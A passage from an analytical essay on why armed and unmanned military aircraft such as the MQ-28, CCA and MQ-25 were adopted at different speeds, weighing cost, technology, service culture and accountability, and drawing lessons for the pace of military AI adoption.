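Australia has already come closer to that. The MQ-28 Ghost Bat, which Boeing's Australian branch developed with the Royal Australian Air Force, first flew in February 2021. Boeing at first emphasized surveillance and electronic warfare, and gave the aircraft a removable nose so crews could change its sensors. In December 2025 an MQ-28 destroyed a jet-powered target drone with an AIM-120, the missile the American drones later fired. Rogoway counts this test and Turkey's test with the Kizilelma as forerunners of the American shots.

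In the Australian test, a crewed Super Hornet found the target and shared its position, the MQ-28 moved into place, and the crew of an E-7A radar plane authorized the shot. The person who authorizes a shot therefore does not have to be a fighter pilot. An E-7A can also stay much farther from the enemy than a fighter, which would matter if air forces wanted to send drones ahead without fighters.

Like the Predator, the MQ-28 began as a drone that mainly gathered information and later gained the ability to attack. UCLASS moved from a planned strike role to refueling, and became the Navy's tanker program. Boeing builds both the MQ-28 and the tanker, so the company's skills do not explain the difference. The MQ-28 flies from ordinary runways, and its sponsors could add a missile to an aircraft that had already flown.

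### A combat role or a support role with missiles?

People who see the CCA as a return to combat can point to its weapons and missions. It carries missiles, and the Air Force intends to fly it in contested airspace. The Congressional Research Service lists attacks on aircraft and ground targets among its possible missions. Australian Aviation's *US Air Force taps Anduril, General Atomics for loyal wingman fleet* (2026) contrasts these "combat-capable" aircraft with traditional drones. The "fighter" designation is weak evidence for this view, since the Air Force can give an aircraft any designation it chooses.

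Skeptics can question whether the drone has a mission of its own. The Air Force told Congress in 2025 that CCA would enhance crewed aircraft, not replace them. In 2023 an official calculated the planned fleet of 1,000 by assigning two drones to each of about 500 crewed fighters. One of the research projects behind the CCA was called the Off-Board Weapons Station, which suggests a drone that carries extra missiles for another aircraft. Wilsbach has also said that CCA could help by confusing enemy aircraft, as decoys do.

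By this second standard, though, much ordinary fighter flying would count as support. A human wingman also follows a flight leader's orders and often fires only with permission, yet that is not usually called a support role. The comparison has limits, because a human wingman can take over if the leader is shot down, and the Air Force has not said that a CCA could.

The CCA has a combat role because it attacks targets itself, but that role is subordinate and differs from the one the Air Force gave up in 2006. The X-45 was supposed to destroy air defenses deep inside enemy territory, while the first CCAs will mainly help fighters against other aircraft. The Air Force's 2025 report to Congress described a "counter air role" for them, and both live shots used an air-to-air missile. Attacks on ground targets may follow, but no program in this group has yet restored the independent deep strike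 that the Navy wanted in 2011.

The Air Force also wants 500 new drones to succeed its MQ-9 Reapers, according to Trevithick. Reapers fly without a fighter nearby, so a well-armed successor could be more independent than a CCA. Such a drone would help settle the argument only if the Air Force meant it for defended airspace.

### What changed after 2006

Cost explains much of the return. If cost matters, armed drones should do better when they are much cheaper than a crewed fighter, as the CCA is. The Air Force also needed cheap aircraft more than it had in 2006. In 2021 General Mark Kelly, who led its fighter command, said the existing fighter fleet would not succeed in a plausible war over Taiwan. The Mitchell Institute, cited by CSIS, found that by 2022 the fleet was less than half its 1990 size and about 80 percent of the fighters had outlived their planned service lives. The institute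 belongs to an association that campaigns for the Air Force, but the age and number of the aircraft are easy to check.

Robert Work had also faced a shortage of fighters in 2015, and he responded by buying more crewed jets. The Air Force responded to its shortage by turning to drones as well, partly because crewed fighters had become so expensive. Kendall said in 2023 that the next one would cost "multiple hundreds of millions" of dollars. The Air Force also now had the option of a drone that could join the fleet by the end of the decade, which Work did not have.

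Cheap drones were conceivable in 2006, however. The price depended partly on what officials asked for, and they asked for less in the 2020s. This supports the view that money and requirements together led to the repurposing, and weakens any claim that armed drones had simply been unaffordable.

Better technology also helped bring armed drones back, but it resulted partly from spending. CSIS traces the CCA to six Pentagon research projects, including the DARPA program that flew AI agents in the X-62A. It calculated that the CCA program would spend more in its first two years than all six projects had spent in a decade. The Air Force's experience suggests that the Navy may have given up similar progress when it stopped flying the X-47B.

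The software still has limits. The Belfer Center (2025), a research center at Harvard, lists human distrust, delays and errors in AI systems among the reasons to keep a person involved. A speaker in *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* told a conference of the Air Force's main support association that pilots had to trust the drones to do what they asked. The return of armed drones fits the technology explanation's prediction that the easiest missions would come first, because these drones fly close to crewed aircraft and a person approves each shot.

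The CCA program is evidence against the broadest version of the pilot-culture explanation. CSIS had called the Air Force a "stubborn laggard" on remotely flown drones and blamed its pilot-centric leadership. But CSIS took the service's 2024 plan to spend $8.9 billion on CCA over five years as proof that it was now serious. Wilsbach, who promotes the program, is a fighter pilot himself.

The narrower claim, that pilots accept drones that assist them, has held up well. Everstine reported in *USAF* that the F-22 was the only aircraft the service had firmly chosen to pair with CCA. In the 2027 budget, the Air Force requested 62 new crewed fighters alongside the first CCA, and it is developing another crewed fighter, the F-47. In 2024, Kendall was only "reasonably confident" that this next fighter would have a pilot. It does, as the culture explanation would predict, although no drone was ready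 to do the same job.

Pairing the drone with a fighter fits the technology, culture, accountability and money explanations, so it is poor evidence for any one of them. It puts a person near the decision to fire, and it can save money because a drone that receives a target's position from a fighter, as the MQ-28 did, can carry a cheaper radar. The Air Force may have chosen the pairing partly because nobody with a say in the program had a strong reason to object.

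Settled rules on who authorizes a shot do not explain why armed drones returned when they did. The Pentagon has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012, and crews had been authorizing missile launches from Predators since 2001. The assurance that a person will decide on every CCA shot makes the program easier to defend, and it fits the view that accountability worries limit what the software may do without stopping the aircraft. But the Air Force left the X-45 program even though it had planned in 2003 to have people authorize that aircraft's use of weapons.

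## What this implies for the pace of military AI adoption

The US Navy landed an X-47B on a carrier in July 2013. Its own version of the MQ-25 first flew twelve years and nine months later, on April 25, 2026, with Navy and Boeing operators controlling it from the ground (Naval Air Warfare Center Aircraft Division, *MQ-25A Stingray achieves successful first flight, advancing future of naval aviation*, 2026). Other programs took between 17 months and about 21 years to go from a roughly comparable starting point to the next big step.

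| Starting point | Next step | Time between |
|---|---|---|
| Plan to arm the Predator, May 2000 | First missile strike, October 2001 | 17 months |
| First flight of the Kizilelma, December 2022 | First three delivered, November 2026 | 3 years 11 months |
| First flight of a CCA, August 2025 | First 150 built, planned by the end of the decade | 4 to 5 years |
| First flight of Taranis, August 2013 | StormShroud jamming drone in service, May 2025 | 11 years 9 months |
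| X-47B carrier landing, July 2013 | First flight of the Navy's MQ-25, April 2026 | 12 years 9 months |
| X-47B carrier landing, July 2013 | MQ-25 in service, planned for February 2029 | 15 years 7 months |
| First flight of nEUROn, December 2012 | French combat drone in service, planned for about 2033 | about 21 years |

In the three quickest cases, engineers started with an aircraft close to the one they expected to field. Baykar put the Kizilelma on its production line in March 2022, nine months before it flew, and beat its 2023 target for a first flight, as Anadolu Ajansı reported. The X-47B, Taranis and nEUROn were test aircraft, so someone still had to decide what the next aircraft was for and then design it. Even a demonstrator closer to the final design did not save the Navy much time. UAS Vision's *US Navy’s First Production Boeing MQ-25 Stingray Completes Maiden Flight* (2026) notes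 that the Navy's tanker first flew almost seven years after Boeing's demonstrator.

Officials took two years and seven months after the carrier landing to announce a tanker, and another two and a half years to choose Boeing. Boeing then took seven years and eight months to fly the Navy's version. About 40 percent of the time between the landing and that flight passed before any company had a contract to build the aircraft.

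### Cost and organizational change

Michael Horowitz, the political scientist who worried about the tanker in 2016, had published a theory about delays like these, known as adoption-capacity theory, in his 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*. He argued that how fast and how far an innovation spreads depends largely on how much it costs and how much an armed force has to change to use it. He called the cost "financial intensity" and the capacity for change "organizational capital." A country that cannot afford an innovation may look for a substitute, such as an alliance with a country that has it. Even a country with the money may fail to adopt it if that would mean overhauling how it recruits, trains and fights.

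| Aircraft | Cost | Organizational change |
|---|---|---|
| Stealthy strike drone | Probably high, though officials published no estimate | High: new squadrons and careers, and a mission taken from crewed jets |
| MQ-25 tanker | Officials expected it to be low; now about $256 million each, including development | Low: fighter pilots keep their missions and lose a chore |
| CCA | About $25 million each | Moderate: fighter pilots have to learn to command drones |

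On this reading, the strike drone should come last, as it has. The theory also helps explain why officials found the tanker attractive in 2016, since they expected it to be cheap and it required little change from pilots. It is less clear whether the tanker or the CCA should come first, because the tanker requires less change but costs far more. The CCA has moved faster, which suggests that cost mattered more here, although not having to land on a ship may also have helped.

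Horowitz was mainly explaining why innovations spread among countries and armed groups, so applying his theory to two services of one country stretches it. In his work on suicide bombing, he treated older groups as less able to change, but critics argued that size was a better measure of that capacity. If age is the measure, the Air Force should adapt faster than the Navy, because it dates from 1947 and the Navy from the eighteenth century. But the two services have similar numbers of people, so using size instead would predict little difference.

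### If money sets the pace

If cost is the main obstacle, cheaper drones and larger budgets should speed adoption. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which tests drones and the software that coordinates them. The group received $225.9 million the year before. But Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reported that only $1 billion of the request was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on Congress passing a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate.

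Less than a third of that $53.6 billion would buy unmanned systems. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense, divides the full amount as follows in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026).

| Purpose | Request ($ billion) |
|---|---|
| Buying unmanned systems for air, sea and land | 16.9 |
| Defending against enemy drones | 14.4 |
| Supplying and moving drones under attack | 13.5 |
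| Software that lets drones work together | 4.5 |
| People, training and exercises | 4.3 |

The Pentagon put the money in a one-time bill partly to have longer to spend it, which its officials considered useful when technology changes quickly. In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was still seeking roughly $50 billion in one-time money to go from thousands of autonomous weapons to millions, according to *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026). It was unclear whether this was the same money.

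Congress was unlikely to fund the Pentagon's drones through a reconciliation bill. Two senior Republican senators doubted in June that such a bill could pass. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that the department might cut expensive traditional weapons to protect its drones (Freedberg, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*, 2026). By November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee was saying that a $350 billion bill was "not going to happen" (Newsroom America, *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill*, 2026).

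The Senate bill would add $3 billion for the autonomy group, according to *Defense, 2027*, a summary by Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans. If that comes on top of the $1 billion already in the regular request, the group would get about 18 times its 2026 budget but only 7 percent of what the Pentagon wanted. The bill would also add $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35s.

The senators had a reason to prefer a smaller sum that lasts. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* notes that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous one-time money almost a year after Congress passed it. Robert Grant's comparison of ten drone programs supports the senators' preference, since he found that steady funding mattered more than a large amount. But the committee also moved $5.7 billion of F-35 money from the one-time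 request into the regular budget, almost twice what it added for the autonomy group. Like the officials of 2016, lawmakers were ranking their needs, and they again ranked crewed fighters high.

The Pentagon's plan emphasizes small drones, including one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit the target. Even full funding would not have brought back the carrier strike drone the Navy wanted in 2011. A larger autonomy budget could therefore speed up drone adoption in general without advancing that aircraft.

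### If technology sets the pace

Rapid progress in AI should help most in programs that lacked adequate software. Better AI would probably have saved the Navy little time on its tanker, which was delayed mainly by wiring, parts, suppliers and the years spent deciding what to build. It should help more with a drone that hunts mobile missile launchers under jamming, because no one had shown by 2016 that software could do this reliably.

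AI can spread much faster when it doesn't need a new aircraft. In April 2017 Robert Work, who had chosen the tanker a little over a year earlier, set up Project Maven to use AI to find objects in drone video. American forces were using an early version in the Middle East by that December, eight years before the Navy received its first tanker. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which runs the Pentagon's AI programs, describes Project Maven's successor, the Maven Smart System, as a platform that combines sensor data to detect objects in real time.

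Maven was easier to adopt than an autonomous combat aircraft. It used video from drones that were already flying, and analysts could check its suggestions or ignore them. Updating it did not require a factory, a failure would not damage a ship, and nobody had to give up a squadron. Planning software has most of the same advantages, and staff officers can try it in an exercise before they rely on it in a war.

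In January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three memoranda that set up seven "Pace-Setting Projects," require wider access to data and expand computing power. The strategy also has a "model parity" rule, under which the department should be able to use new commercial models within 30 days of their public release, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*. By comparison, more than 12 years passed between the X-47B's landing and the MQ-25's first flight.

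That ratio exaggerates the difference, since making a model available only starts adoption. Officers still have to learn when it fails, connect it to their data and change how they work. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) counted this as the department's third AI acceleration strategy in four years. The strategy repeated an earlier goal of making data centrally available, which suggests that the department changes more slowly than officials write strategies for it.

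The budget request suggests that the Pentagon values software for more than its use in drones. The Pentagon asked for $46 billion for government-owned AI computing, nearly as much as for the whole drone initiative, and $500 million for the Pace-Setting Projects. The $500 million would pay for AI in cyber operations, intelligence reporting, manufacturing and maintenance. Most of these are support roles too, but the military could adopt AI for them without a dispute over who flies the aircraft. All of this money was also in the one-time request, so it faced the same trouble in Congress.

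### If service culture sets the pace

The Army tried for ten years to pair attack helicopters with drones and gave up in 2025. Jake Steckler, a former Army aviation officer who worked on the project, describes the attempt in *Army Aviation's Wasted Decade* (2026). The project is a useful comparison because the Army already had both aircraft and gave the drone a support role that should not have threatened pilots.

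The idea had worked in Iraq in 2006, when a group called Task Force ODIN flew drones with Apache helicopters to find roadside bombs and the people who planted them. Its soldiers modified the drones as they went and used some to relay radio signals where ground towers could not reach. The brigade's commander told Steckler that using drones and helicopters together had raised the success rate of missions by as much as 15 percent, where success meant killing the enemy without losing any Americans.

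A decade later the Army put Apaches and RQ-7 Shadow drones in the same squadrons. The Shadow was unarmed, familiar and cheaper than an armed drone. It was also a poor partner:

- It took too long to launch for Apache crews who had to leave at a moment's notice.
- It could not fly in winds that the helicopters handled routinely.
- It was loud and needed a solid runway, while the squadrons trained to stay hidden and fly from rough ground.
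- Badly placed antennas caused trouble with the connection to the Apache's cockpit.

The helicopter and drone platoons were also mismatched in training and experience. Officers who had been through flight school led the helicopter platoons, while enlisted soldiers with less training flew the drones. Their platoon leaders did not need any experience operating drones. The Army investigated drone crashes almost as thoroughly as helicopter crashes, which discouraged crews from testing the Shadow's limits.

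Bad news did not reach senior leaders. Steckler's squadron was the first to qualify Apache and Shadow crews together at the Army's highest level of aerial gunnery, and the Army named it the top aviation battalion in 2021. But the squadron had arranged the training around what the Shadow could do, and some units going to the Middle East left their Shadows at home.

Steckler blames culture first, arguing that Army leaders could imagine drones only as helpers for helicopters. Much of the evidence also fits a simpler explanation, that the Army chose the wrong drone and did not want to pay for a better one. Culture better explains why the Army kept going for ten years. The case is a warning for the CCA program because it shows that a cheap drone in a role pilots accept can still fail if it cannot keep up with their aircraft or if its crews cannot report problems honestly.

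If culture is the main obstacle, war losses or pressure from outside the services should speed adoption. Ukraine has had a strong reason to adopt drones and little time to argue about them. Rhodes, in *Land Power Library*, notes that many Ukrainian drone strikes have used commercial or closely related drones. He adds that adaptation is often more decisive in wartime than in peacetime, when culture and purchasing rules matter more.

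But Ukraine did more than buy cheap aircraft. It has over 30 schools and centers that train drone operators, and the head of one said certain skills were "impossible" to teach in a month. Steckler contrasts this with a three-week U.S. Army course that had 28 students in August 2025. Ukrainian units also want engineers near the front to update their drones against the latest jamming. This fits Horowitz's theory well, since the drones were affordable and the war pushed the army to reorganize around them.

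Ukraine is weaker evidence about AI. Steckler cites an analyst who attributes 80 percent of a drone's success to its pilot's skill. If that is roughly right, most of the early gains came from skilled pilots rather than software. Ukraine also did not have to build a stealthy jet that could land on a carrier. Major General Clair Gill, who headed the Army's aviation center, warned in October 2025 against taking the war's lessons too far, and said the Army's current aircraft would stay for a long time. He may be right about the lessons, but an aviation commander has an interest in keeping the current aircraft.

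The Pentagon is now trying to apply outside pressure without waiting for a major war. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with a four-star commander and some of the powers of a military service. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). He also introduced new career fields for people who operate autonomous systems.

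Stephen Rosen's theory of military innovation suggests that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command would matter through its effect on careers, because it could give drone specialists a route to senior rank outside units led by pilots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want to name a commander by January 7, 2027, and have the command partly working by October 1. Congress must pass a law to give the command its full powers, although the memo allows Hegseth to delegate some of his own if Congress does not act. The services still control most careers and aircraft budgets, so the command could also become another place to put drones that aviators do not want.

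### If accountability sets the pace

Rules could speed adoption by clarifying what a program has to prove or by requiring it to prove less. The Pentagon has recently tried the second approach. Defense One reported that the January strategy left ethics out, and MeriTalk's *Pentagon Unveils AI Acceleration Strategy* quotes Hegseth's promise to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers."

If accountability had been the main constraint, the services should soon propose combat aircraft that choose their own targets. None had done so publicly by early December 2026, and the Air Force still requires a person to authorize every shot from a CCA. But less than a year is too little time to conclude much, because a new aircraft program usually takes longer than that to appear in a budget.

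The $4.5 billion request for software that lets drones work together will be a better test. It includes work on "intent-based tasking," in which a person states a goal and the drones work out how to achieve it. The rules on autonomous weapons hardly matter if the goal is to photograph a port, but drones told to destroy any launcher in an area would need the Pentagon's senior review.

Targeting software mostly falls outside that review because it only recommends targets for an officer to select. AI can therefore influence whom the armed forces attack well before they let a drone fire on its own. The officer remains formally accountable, but may have little time to question any recommendation when many need quick approval. Rules written for aircraft and missiles could slow the adoption of autonomous weapons but have little effect on targeting software, which is less visible and being adopted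 faster.

### Is slow adoption a loss or a safeguard?

People who want faster adoption worry about rivals. China has continued with a stealthy combat drone while the US Navy has spent a decade on a tanker. The Senate Appropriations Committee criticized the "slow and incomplete application" of battlefield lessons in American training and doctrine. Starting late also delays learning, because a service can buy drones in a year or two, but its operators and commanders gain experience, including of how the drones fail, only by using them.

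The opposing view is that delay gives testers time to find faults and governments time to agree on rules. This time is especially important for software that learns from data, and it matters more as the number of drones grows, since a million drones with the same software could all make the same mistake. The MQ-25's cybersecurity tests should run until October 2028, and the Navy could still find faults in them that would otherwise appear at sea.

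Both arguments have merit, but the second assumes that people use the extra time to learn. The Navy stopped flying the X-47Bs early, and the Army flew Shadows with Apaches for years but rewarded units for reporting success. Neither delay produced much of the knowledge that would justify it. The X-62A team, by contrast, learned quickly while keeping safety pilots aboard.

A program can therefore move quickly and still test as it goes, and a slow pace does not guarantee care. The Pentagon's current push risks speeding up buying without speeding up testing. It asked for more than 200 times as much money for its autonomy group in the same year that it proposed cutting its testing office by two-thirds.

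### How far a few aircraft can guide predictions

Large combat aircraft are an unusual way for AI to enter an armed force because they are expensive, take years to build and compete directly with the aircraft that senior officers used to fly. All of this is less true of small drones and office software, so the MQ-25's timeline probably overstates how long armed forces will take to adopt most AI.

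The measured delays also depend on the start and end dates chosen. Counting from Boeing's contract would cut the MQ-25's delay to first flight from nearly 13 years to less than eight. Counting the Air Force's effort from the X-45's last tests in 2005 would make the CCA look slower than the tanker. The American cases share one Congress and one set of purchasing rules, and the quickest foreign case, the Kizilelma, comes from a private company with unusual political access. The comparison also leaves out secret programs, which could change it.

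The aircraft also work differently from current AI. The MQ-25 follows a mission plan that people prepare before takeoff, and Navy officials did not describe the X-47B as learning to fly from experience. The twelve years and nine months between the two aircraft show how slowly one service adopted an unmanned aircraft, but they are much weaker evidence of how it will treat software that improves every few months and can run on equipment it already owns.
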